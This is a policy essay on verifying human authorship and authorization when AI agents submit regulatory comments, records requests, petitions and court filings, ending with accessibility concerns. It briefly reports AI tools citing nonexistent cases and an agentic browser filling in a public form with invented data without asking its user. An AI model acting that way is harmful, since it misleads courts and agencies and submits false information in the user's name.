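Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 13 July 2026. As introduced, the bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible", when a comment arrives, whether a human submitted it. It does not specify what an agency should do with a comment that fails this check. Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments, following guidance from the White House's budget office.

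The bill separately defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software rather than a human, so a comment can pass one test and fail the other.

| Comment | Did a human submit it? | Is it computer-generated? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria tells her agent what she thinks, and it writes and submits the comment | No | Probably not, because the substance is hers |
| A resident asks a chatbot for objections and pastes them into the form | Yes | Yes |
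| A firm's clerk writes a letter and submits it in the neighbour's name | Yes | No |

The one fraudulent comment among the three passes both tests. Higgins told the committee that he began working on the problem before AI, after seeing identical comments from false profiles. Yet his bill does not define a falsely attributed comment or require anyone to ask whether the person named had agreed.

The bill's rules on mass comments are more useful. Agencies would have to label them and could post one example with the number of matching submissions, instead of thousands of copies. The bill describes mass comments as a vital part of the process and would not change how agencies consider them. It has no similar protection for computer-generated comments, so an agency might decide to ignore those. Congress's auditors would have two years to report how common computer-generated comments are and predict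 how common they will be five years later.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform approved an amended version of the bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats cast all the votes against, according to Legis1. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins says he had already changed the language to address the minority's concerns. The bill does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it.

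### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) includes a non-binding recommendation to federal agencies on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, which treats the three types differently.

It suggests that agencies use software to group similar texts among mass comments, and it lets them invite organizers to send one comment with many signatures. This saves work, but an agency that counts the signatures without checking any of them repeats the mistake made with the old regulations.gov form.

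Agencies that can identify computer-generated comments should flag them or store them separately. If an agency relies on one in its final rule, it should say so. Agencies with their own websites should consider a test such as reCAPTCHA, which the conference distinguishes from technology that makes commenters prove who they are. Regulations.gov also has an interface that lets identifiable organizations submit large numbers of comments by software. H.R. 9643, as introduced, makes no exception for that interface, so a strict human check could block the submissions the government built it to receive.

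The advice on false attribution is the best part. A person who finds her name on a comment she did not submit should be able to have the agency remove the comment or make it anonymous, even after the deadline. If the agency wants to rely on the comment's content, it should keep an anonymous version in the public file. However, people can complain only if they know about the false comment, and most never search a docket for their own names.

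The conference is returning to the subject. In April 2026 it sought consultants for six projects, one of them on processing public comments (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). On 26 October it asked the public how agencies should handle comments in rulemaking, with responses due by 28 December (listed in PolicyRisk, *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*). Any new recommendation will come after that, and it could usefully define false attribution by whether the named person consented.

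### Four designs and their errors

An agency writing its own policy can choose among four basic designs. It can accept only submissions from humans, require people to disclose their use of AI, accept agents that carry credentials, or skip identity checks on the grounds that only the arguments matter.

Under the design based on credentials, the agency could ask only agents for a credential and let anyone who types a comment submit it freely, or it could ask everyone for one. In the table, the firm's clerks paste its letters into the form by hand and deny using AI. "Error" means the agency refuses a comment it should accept or accepts one under a false name.

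| Who sends the comment | Human-only | Disclosure of AI use | Credentials for agents only | Credentials for everyone | No identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resident writing for herself | Correct | Correct | Correct | Error if she has no credential | Correct |
| Maria's agent | Error, refused | Correct, but with an AI label | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A firm using the neighbour's name | Error, accepted | Error, accepted | Error, accepted | Correct, unless the firm has a credential in his name | Error if anyone relies on the name |
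| A firm inventing a resident | Error, accepted | Error, accepted | Error, accepted | Correct, unless an issuer was fooled | Error if anyone counts her |

The human-only rule gives the wrong result in three of the four cases. It would still catch a firm that submits everything by software and makes no effort to avoid detection, but paying people to pass the test costs very little.

Mandatory disclosure is inexpensive and excludes nobody, and a reader who knows that software wrote a comment can check its citations more carefully. But the form relies on the firm to admit what it is doing, and officials may give Maria's comment less weight if she answers honestly. The label is also vague, because a resident who had a model correct her grammar would tick the same box as one who had it invent her objections.

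California has a limited disclosure law for bots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. As described, the law doesn't cover a bot's comment on a clean-air rule.

A better form would include two questions about authorization: "Are you sending this for someone else?" and "Has that person approved this exact text?" Maria's agent could answer yes to both. The firm could lie, but that would be a specific false statement about a named man, which an investigator could check with one phone call. A denial that it used AI would be much harder to disprove.

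Accepting credentials from agents corrects only the error in Maria's case. The firm avoids the requirement by having a person do the typing. To stop the firm, the agency would also have to require credentials from residents who write for themselves, and some of them won't have one.

Agencies already deal with delegates. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) includes a recommendation on assistance and representation by nonlawyers in agency cases. A rule for AI agents would extend this arrangement, but a signed permission would replace registration and personal liability, which software can't have.

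### The case for checking nobody

The design with no identity check suits rulemaking better than it first appears. Suppose a comment shows that the agency's emissions formula counts the same heater twice. The agency should correct the formula whether the comment came from Maria, a gas company or a program that nobody authorized. If the agency discards the comment because its sender failed an identity check, the mistake stays in the rule, and a court may send the rule back because the agency never answered a significant objection.

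Wrongly refusing a comment can also do much more harm than accepting an unnecessary one, because the refused comment may have contained a fact that nobody else knew. An unnecessary comment takes up some reading time, and software can group it with others that make the same point. An agency that checks nobody can't wrongly refuse a comment this way, collects no identity data that someone could steal, and leaves room for anonymous critics.

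The design could even make sockpuppets pointless. A firm sends 20,000 letters because it expects somebody to count them. If officials ignored volume and published no totals, the firm would do better to pay one engineer to write one good comment. Federal law would allow officials to ignore volume. Marcum and Paine (2026), two former officials who read public comments for the government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They also warn that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule.

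Their figures suggest that most dockets do not receive huge numbers of comments. They counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets, an average of about 317, and a few enormous dockets raise that average. It would make little sense to require credentials on every docket because of these few. But large dockets are becoming more common. Published comments averaged 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, and the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets.

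The weak point is the assumption that officials will ignore the numbers, which the South Coast board may not have done. Reporters treated the inflated total on the White House's proposed grant rules as a measure of public interest. Marcum and Haddad found that the operator of regulations.gov removed the question that allowed inflated totals, then a week later relabelled the count and rewrote the description beside it. A clearer label helps, but people will still quote the number.

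Testimony is another exception, because it needs a real witness. The neighbour also has a grievance even if no official counts his letter, because anyone who searches the docket will find him opposing a rule he may support. Somebody also has to read the submissions, and Cohn (2026), in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules*, describes the volume at the US tax agency and the Treasury as overwhelming.

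An agency can address most of this without checking every commenter. It can mark all names as unverified, contact the people whose testimony it wants to use, and either publish no total or publish one it has audited.

### Records requests, benefits and petitions

Outside rulemaking, the argument for checking nobody works less well, for different reasons in each process.

A records office rarely needs a requester's name, but it must divide its staff's time among requesters. An agent that sends a California city 500 requests starts 500 ten-day response periods. If the office limits each requester to five open requests, one person can get around the limit by using 100 names. To enforce the limit, the office needs to recognize repeat requesters, and a code that works only at that office would let it do this without learning who they are. The office could also process small requests before large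 ones, which would protect other people from a flood of requests without any identity check.

A human-only rule would be the wrong remedy for burdensome records requests, because it wouldn't limit their size. A person could still ask for ten years of a department's emails in a single request, and the rule would block an agent that asked for one page. A request for a person's own file is different and needs the same checks as a benefits claim.

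A benefits office has to establish who Maria is and what she has allowed her agent to do. Without those checks, an impostor could apply in her name or have her payments sent to another account. Her own agent could also do serious harm by acting outside its scope, for example by withdrawing an appeal she wanted to continue. The argument about the value of anonymous comments doesn't apply to these checks.

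Petition signatures contain no argument to weigh and all count equally, so officials can't set aside false ones by reading them carefully, as they could with weak comments. If a measure needs 10,000 signatures to reach the ballot and a firm adds 2,000 from invented people to 8,000 real ones, voters would have to decide on a measure that fell a fifth short of the required support.

### An intake procedure that matches the check to the stakes

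A receiving body could combine the best parts of these designs by accepting submissions first, then checking them according to how it plans to use them.

1. **Decide what the submission is for.** Before opening a docket or a form, the agency states whether it will weigh arguments, rely on personal accounts, report a count, release information or decide someone's rights. One comment may serve two purposes. Maria's might contain both an argument about costs and a description of her asthma.

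2. **Accept the submission and send a receipt.** The agency records the time of arrival and does not run a detector of AI-written text. It may limit how fast unidentified software can submit, but it doesn't discard what has already arrived. The receipt goes to the principal as well as the agent if the agency has a way to reach her.

3. **Ask who is speaking and who is sending.** The form has separate fields for the principal and the agent, and it asks whether the principal approved the exact text, chose only a position, or gave a general permission. People may leave the name blank where the law allows anonymous comments.

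4. **Apply the check for that use.** The agency asks for more only when a mistake would cost more.

| How the agency will use the submission | What it checks | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| To consider an argument or data | Whether the claim is true | The sender's identity |
| To rely on personal testimony | Whether the person exists and stands by the account | Proof from commenters whose accounts it does not use |
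| To report how many people took each side | One code per person and a position each person signed, or a random audit | Legal names, unless the audit needs them |
| To answer a request for public records | A working address, and a way to recognize repeat requesters if there is a backlog | Proof that the requester is human |
| To validate a petition | Each signer's eligibility, her approval of the text, and that she signs once | Which software helped her |
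| To release a private file or decide a benefit | The person's identity, a delegation token for this act, and whether she has revoked it | How the agent drafted the application |

5. **Explain a failed check and allow time to fix it.** If Maria's token has the wrong docket number, the agency tells her so and gives her a few days. Once she corrects it, the submission keeps its original date. Someone who has no credential can use another method, such as a telephone call or a visit. A failed check on a comment affects only the count and the name beside it, and staff still read the argument. For a benefit, the office holds the payment or change until it has an answer.

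6. **Audit before using a number.** If officials plan to cite a total, staff first run a random audit of the people named. Sixty completed checks may be enough for a docket, but a petition needs more if the result is close, because a few hundred signatures could decide it. If many errors come from one agent, staff contact its operator.

7. **Publish the result and keep corrections open.** The agency reports verified and unverified supporters separately, explains how it checked them, and gives people a simple way to search for their names and disown a comment.

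On the clean-air docket, staff would read Maria's comment and the firm's letter on the day they arrived. They would add Maria to the verified total once her phone supplied a code and her signed position. The firm's letter would stay in the unverified total because the neighbour had signed nothing. If he found the letter a month after the deadline, the agency would remove his name and reduce the unverified total by one, but it would still have to answer the letter's point about the cost of a heat pump.

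## How courts establish who is responsible for a filing

A lawsuit forces somebody else to respond, so a court can't ignore who filed it, as an agency can with an anonymous comment. Suppose a credit bureau has mixed up Maria's file with a stranger's, and she wants to sue it in a US federal court. She has no lawyer, so her AI agent drafts the complaint, the document that opens the case. Before anyone considers her argument, the court needs a person who will answer for what the complaint contains.

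### What a signature commits the signer to

Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires a signature on every pleading, written motion and other paper. A lawyer signs for a client, and a party without a lawyer signs "personally". The signer must also give a postal address, an email address and a telephone number. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party promptly signs it.

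Whoever presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its purpose is not to harass or delay, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have, or will likely have, supporting evidence. If any of this is untrue, the judge can impose a fine, order payment of the other side's costs, or issue another order to deter a repeat. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing.

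Courts can sanction people for a filing even if they sincerely believed what it said. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a directory publisher accused a competitor of copying its listings, including errors it had planted as traps. Most of the supposed errors that the trial court checked were in fact correct entries. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against the publisher, which had a lawyer but had also signed papers itself. The court judged the publisher by whether its inquiry had been objectively reasonable. Maria would therefore struggle to excuse citing an invented court decision by saying that she trusted her agent, though judges do make allowances for people without lawyers.

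Courts in England and Wales put more weight on what the party believes. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a claim must include a "statement of truth" that the party believes the facts in it. Anyone who makes a false statement in such a document without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court, which can end in prison. A lawyer may sign for a client, but the court then treats the signature as the lawyer's assurance that the client authorized it and that the lawyer explained the consequences.

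An English lawyer can't pass responsibility for legal research back to the client. In a claim against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The High Court considered the case in 2025 together with *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

### Filing through somebody's account

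Most lawyers now file through an online account. Under Rule 5 of the federal rules, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, a filing counts as a person's signature if it comes through her account, she authorized it, and her name is on the signature block. But the filing system can detect only the login and the name, not whether she authorized the filing.

Some courts already anticipate that helpers will log in for filers. The Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* forbids anyone to knowingly let a person other than the filer's "authorized agent" use the filer's login and password, and the Court of Federal Claims' *RCFC Appendix E* contains nearly the same restriction. The term "authorized agent" fits a lawyer's assistant well, but it is less clear how it applies to software, which the law normally treats as a tool rather than an agent. A court could reasonably treat a login by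 Maria's program as Maria using her own account.

Maria may not have an e-filing account, however. Rule 5 lets people without lawyers file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it, and the Court of Federal Claims requires an order. Without that permission, Maria may have to file on paper, which makes it harder for an agent to file without her noticing.

This may change. In September, U.S. Courts (2026) reported that the judiciary's rules committee had voted unanimously to publish proposed amendments on electronic filing and service by self-represented litigants. The public can comment until February 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Usha Jain (20-AP-C)*, a page that tracks a suggestion about access to the filing system. The committees may still revise or withdraw the proposals. If more people without lawyers get filing accounts, courts will have a stronger reason to establish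 who authorized each filing.

### Why permission does not replace a licence

Maria could sign a power of attorney that lets her nephew make a client's decisions in her lawsuits, such as whether to sue, hire a lawyer or accept a settlement. Unless he is a licensed lawyer, he normally could not write and sign her motions or argue them in court. Federal law lets parties conduct their cases personally or through counsel, and state laws forbid the unauthorized practice of law.

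The restriction is old, but some states took a different approach. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) describes *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent. The court explained that the licensing law protected the client against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter.

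Requiring a licensed lawyer protects Maria's opponent and the court as well as Maria, because a bad filing harms them too and a lawyer who misleads them can lose his licence. Maria might be allowed to waive the requirement if it protected only her, but she can't waive their protection. Like a power of attorney, a delegation token proves that she gave permission, but it can't supply the missing qualification because she has no power to give it.

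Her AI agent can't get a licence, and its operator, Harbor, would usually struggle to get one too. Since 1917, Illinois has banned corporations from providing legal services to customers. England also reserves litigation on someone else's behalf for authorized people and firms, but an AI business can apply for authorization. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported a court victory for a firm that the solicitors' regulator had approved the previous year. Authorization gives the client a regulated firm to complain about, no matter which software did the drafting.

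### Drafting, delivering and speaking

An AI agent could help Maria with her case in several ways, and the rules treat them differently.

| What the agent does | Usual position in a US court | Who signs or speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a paper for Maria to review | She may use the help, but whether its supplier is practising law is disputed | Maria |
| Delivers a finished paper | Depends on the rules for filing and accounts | Maria signs before delivery |
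| Decides what to file and sends it without asking | Conflicts with the requirement that she sign personally | Nobody has clearly signed |
| Speaks for her at a hearing | Not allowed unless the judge agrees | Maria or a lawyer must speak |

English courts have long allowed a person without a lawyer to bring a human helper, called a "McKenzie friend", who may sit beside them, take notes and quietly advise. The helper needs the court's permission to address the judge or run the case.

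The best-known attempt to have AI speak in court took place in New York on 26 March 2025. Jerome Dewald was appealing in an employment dispute without a lawyer and had permission to play a recorded video. It showed the appeal judges an AI-generated young man, smiling and wearing a sweater, who introduced himself as "a humble pro se", the legal term for someone who represents himself. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was counsel for the case. Dewald replied, "I generated that. That's not a real person" (Neumeister, 2025, *A man who used an AI avatar in court*). Manzanet-Daniels had the video turned off within seconds and told him she did not appreciate being misled.

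Dewald had wanted an avatar that looked like him but could not make one in time. He later apologized, saying he had expected the avatar to speak without his usual mumbling and stumbling. Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused* describes how he went on to argue in person, pausing often and reading from his phone. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, denied him leave to appeal on 16 December 2025 in *Jerome W. Dewald v Massachusetts Mut. Ins. Co* (2025). Its one-line decision does not mention the avatar.

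The episode is weak evidence about AI representation in general, because the judge objected to the lack of notice and the avatar was delivering a recorded presentation rather than answering questions. If Dewald had disclosed the avatar, the judge might have treated it as a speech aid. An agent that chooses how to answer a judge's questions does much more, because it can concede a point or state a fact that the party has never considered.

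*Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a federal judge had caught an attorney using a chatbot to respond to questions during a hearing, and had barred lawyers from relying on AI for real-time answers in her court. Her order concerns who does the thinking when a judge asks a question, since it was already clear who was responsible in that courtroom.

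### Is the software's maker practising law?

A lawsuit in Chicago tests whether a company that supplies drafting software can be liable. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. According to the insurer, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". The chatbot agreed, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to try to reopen the case. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports the insurer's count of her subsequent filings in that case: 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements. After the court denied her motion to reopen the case, she brought a new lawsuit.

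The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, *GPT, Esquire*, 2026). Its complaint alleges interference with the settlement, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process (*Nippon v. Open AI Complaint*, 2026). In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). It also argues that a language model can't have the knowledge or intent these claims require. The insurer replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool, and alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats through its monitoring. The case was still pending in early October.

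Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while describing the program as a predictor of words. These positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a program can draft a competent motion without intending anything. But calling ChatGPT a tool raises the question of whether the tool was defective. He also points out that the insurer relied on Illinois's older law against unlicensed individuals practicing law rather than the 1917 law on corporations, so a victory for OpenAI might leave the more obvious claim untested.

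Nobody in this dispute seems to doubt that Dela Torre exists or wanted the papers filed. If she had signed a delegation token for each paper, every token would have been valid.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The number of cases with a self-represented party was fairly steady for nearly two decades, then rose sharply.

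| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of non-prisoner civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May. Plaintiffs without lawyers account for the increase. The number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly, and the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers stayed roughly level.

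Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a simple model that helps explain this pattern. Let *v* be what a claim is worth if it succeeds, *d* the cost of drafting the papers oneself, and *p* a lawyer's fee. The chance of success is *q* alone and a higher *r* with a lawyer. Someone sues alone when this is worth more than dropping the claim, so *qv* ≥ *d*, and more than hiring a lawyer, so *qv* − *d* ≥ *rv* − *p*. Together these conditions give a range:

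*d*/*q* ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − *d*)/(*r* − *q*)

Suppose drafting costs Maria $2,000 in time and effort, a lawyer charges $15,000, and her chance of success is 10% alone and 40% with the lawyer. She would sue alone for claims worth between $20,000 and about $43,000. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $400, that range becomes $4,000 to about $49,000. With these invented figures, most of the widening comes from smaller claims that people would otherwise have dropped, so AI would add self-represented cases without taking many away from lawyers.

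Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because AI became available to everyone at about the same time. But the pattern of growth is consistent with that explanation. The growth is concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is telling a well-organized story, and is almost absent in patent and securities cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

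Zhang and colleagues add prisoners' petitions as a comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, but their cases also differ in other ways. The three researchers work for micro1, which produces legal AI benchmarks.

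The complaints themselves provide more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on random samples of 200 complaints a year. It flagged one of 800 from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The samples include lawyers' complaints and too few from people without lawyers, so AI use among them could well be higher. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied only self-represented plaintiffs in two broad categories where the rise was especially pronounced. After subtracting a baseline from before generative AI, he estimated that 13.9% of complaints that did not use a standard form had AI-like drafting. Both methods are more reliable for estimating a trend than for showing that a particular litigant used AI.

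### What a delegation token would add to a signature

Suppose the credit bureau asks the judge to dismiss Maria's case, and her agent drafts a response. A token for filing it might read as follows, with invented values:

```
case:           Maria v. credit bureau, no. 26-1184
permitted act:  file one response to the motion to dismiss
text:           hash 83d0c6
expires:        22 January 2027
signature:      made with Maria's key
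```

The token would provide evidence that Maria authorized the filing, a part of Rule 5 that a login doesn't settle. The hash of the exact text she approved would also reveal any later change. If somebody stole her password and tried to withdraw her case, the system could reject the filing because it had no matching token, provided that the court's software checks tokens and the thief can't use her signing device.

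The token would also keep the agent from filing ten motions or a second lawsuit after this response, which a general instruction to "handle my case" would not do. Such an instruction would also be hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a personal signature on each paper.

If the response cites an invented decision, a judge could use a log to check whether the citation was in the text Maria approved or a filing service added it afterwards, and could consider this when deciding whether to sanction her. Rule 11 provides for sanctions against lawyers, law firms and parties, so Maria would probably need a separate claim to recover anything from Harbor. The log could also expose her strategy to the credit bureau, so routine filings should carry only the hash, the time and her approval. She should keep the conversation herself unless a judge needs it.

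None of this ensures that the response is good. In an October 2026 test of AI agents on legal work, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Chief Magistrate Judge Vera Scanlon of New York's Eastern District recalled a response brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A valid token on that brief would have proved only that somebody approved it.

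A token can't make the agent candid either. Lawyers have a professional duty to disclose binding decisions that hurt their client's case if the other side has missed them. An agent that leaves one out breaks no professional duty, and Maria may not know that the decision exists. The token also wouldn't give the agent a licence, which only a court or regulator can grant.

### Should a person have to sign each paper?

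The argument for letting agents do more is that they can help people who have a valid claim but can't afford a lawyer. Scanlon has seen better pleadings and more informed responses from people without lawyers, despite the invented citations. Shah and Levy found little sign that the additional cases are weaker than earlier ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. The number that settled in a typical quarter rose from about 390 to more than 900. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got something they otherwise wouldn't have, although the data don't include the settlement terms.

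Self-represented plaintiffs very rarely win outright. They lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and they still win fewer than 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is "sort of unclear" whether people are getting more access to justice in substance.

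The case for requiring a human signature is that each filing creates work for everyone else. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers also became busier, so people without lawyers are not the only cause. Courts have not yet slowed down, but they cannot add judges on their own because Congress controls the number of federal judges. The $405 fee for opening a federal case discourages mass lawsuits, but filing another motion in an existing case usually costs nothing. An agent with ongoing permission to file could produce motions for as long as the case lasted.

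Maria might sign a long brief without reading it, much as software developers approve nearly all of their agents' requests. If she does read it, she can confirm its account of what happened to her credit file, but she probably can't tell whether a cited decision supports her argument. Still, having to sign gives her a reason to check the brief and gives the court someone to question.

Signing each paper would also take a party without a lawyer little time. The 23 entries in an average self-represented case include the judge's orders and the other side's papers, so she would have to sign only some of them over six months. Most of the benefit to people without lawyers comes from cheaper drafting, which a signature rule already permits. Courts should let agents draft and deliver papers but require the party to approve each one. To help with part of what she can't judge, courts could automatically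 check at filing that every cited decision exists and give her a few days to correct any that doesn't.

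## Who is shut out, and how to keep a way in

Courts can ask people to approve every filing because most people can read a document and sign it. This is harder for Maria, who needs her agent to type, and harder still for someone who can't see the signing screen. Online commenting spread partly because it removed such obstacles. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that it brought in people with disabilities, caring responsibilities or shift work. New checks could shut some of these people out again.

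### Reading, writing and operating websites with AI

Official documents are often the first obstacle. One contributor to *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* used generative AI to get through a "wall of text" full of legal jargon. But another contributor, who has ADHD, often gives up when a chatbot needs too much prompting. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of research, describes how students with visual and hearing impairments use ChatGPT to summarize texts, structure assignments and manage language difficulties. *Generative AI in aging societies* argues, without data of its own, that older people could ask a chatbot to explain a letter, draft a reply or translate.

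Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, held seven focus groups with 20 people who had a wide range of disabilities, 17 of whom had used generative AI. Many were sceptical of it but kept using it out of necessity. They also had to spend money, take time to check the output, and give up personal data. Researchers call these burdens an "accessibility tax", and an identity check adds to them.

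AI can help people who can't speak hold conversations. People who type to communicate usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, while speakers manage 125 to 185. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Weinberg, who has a speech impairment, carried out on himself. He trained a language model on seven months of his own conversations, then tried its suggestions for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, but some of those suggestions supplied most of a sentence.

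People with limited hand use may control a device by gaze, head movements or facial gestures, as all 16 participants in *AdaptaFace* (2026) had done. An agent that fills in a long form could spare them dozens of selections.

Agents that operate a computer could help blind people too, but are hard for them to supervise. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks, then gave the tasks to AI agents. The better agent completed 78.3% of them under normal conditions, 41.7% when it could use only a keyboard, and 28.3% when it had to work with a magnified screen. The lower figures matter when a person and an agent share a screen. They don't predict how often an agent working alone would fail a blind user, since it doesn't need a magnifier. Sighted users can follow an agent's pointer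 and step in, while blind users get little feedback that they can hear or feel.

In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind people an agent they could use with a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. The agent ran on GPT-5 and fully completed 52.5% of the commands. Today's models are considerably better, but two of the failures would be serious on a public form. The agent sometimes dropped one of the user's conditions or chose the right option without pressing the final button. Maria's agent might leave out her request for help with renters' costs, or never submit the comment at all. If receipts were sent directly to her, a missing one would reveal the second mistake.

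An agent can also invent answers. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) observed a low-vision computer engineer using Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. On a public administration website, Comet filled in a form with made-up data without asking him to confirm it. This was one man in one session, and he was still optimistic about the technology. But a benefits applicant who can't see the screen could easily submit false information this way.

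Users in these studies wanted control more than full automation. One of Kodandaram's participants said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." *Morae* (2025) proposes an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. None of these studies tested whether a disabled person could create, check and revoke a delegation token.

### When does a tool become a delegate?

Maria could produce her comment on the clean-air rule in three ways.

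| Version | What Maria does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated | Speaks every sentence, hears it read back and says "send" | Transcribes and submits |
| Drafted from her notes | Says "asthma, refinery, support the rule, help renters with the cost", then approves a draft | Writes the sentences and submits |
| Composed from a standing instruction | Said "comment for me on air quality" months ago | Finds the docket, chooses a side, writes and submits |

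The software is clearly a tool in the first version and a delegate in the third. But one app could do all three, and the agency's server would receive the same kind of automated submission each time. A strict human-only rule would block all three, including the one in which Maria chose every word.

The share of words that a person wrote is not a reliable test either. Weinberg typed only 8 of the 25 words in a message explaining his research in a mix of Spanish and English, yet he felt that the result was what he meant. In another conversation, he accepted a phrase he had not originally intended to say. A single phrase can matter more than all the rest if it changes the speaker's position. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites evidence that AI writing assistants can shift a text's meaning as well as its style.

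Labelling the text as AI-assisted would invite suspicion of Maria, who has less choice than most commenters about using software. One of Weinberg's friends told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

A better test is whether she chose the position and approved the text before it went out. By that test, the first two comments are hers and the third is not yet. She must also be able to understand what she approves. If a resident who reads only Spanish signs the hash of an English translation, her signature is weak evidence that she agrees with it. Her agent should file the Spanish text as well, and she should sign both. California's new law protects a person's own use of assistive technology, but its volume limit doesn't help an official decide whose comment this is.

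### Where people drop out

An identity check usually starts with a document. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that about 21 million US citizens of voting age had no current driving licence and about 2.6 million had no government photo ID. These figures leave out non-citizens, who may also comment on proposed rules.

Having a genuine ID doesn't guarantee that software will accept it. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that judge whether an ID is genuine. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, four rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard, and one rejected more than 97% of them. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents (0.6%) accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones.

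The next step is often to match a selfie to the photo on the ID. In the same test series, ten of 16 matching systems met all the minimum standards, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). The 1,632 volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 or a Samsung Galaxy S22 (Mobile ID World, *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*). People with older or cheaper phones may do worse. An earlier round of government tests found that the type of phone significantly affected checks for a live face (Biometric Update, *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*).

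In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people, who went through the whole process on their own phones. A rejection could come from the photo capture, the document check, the face match or the test for a live person.

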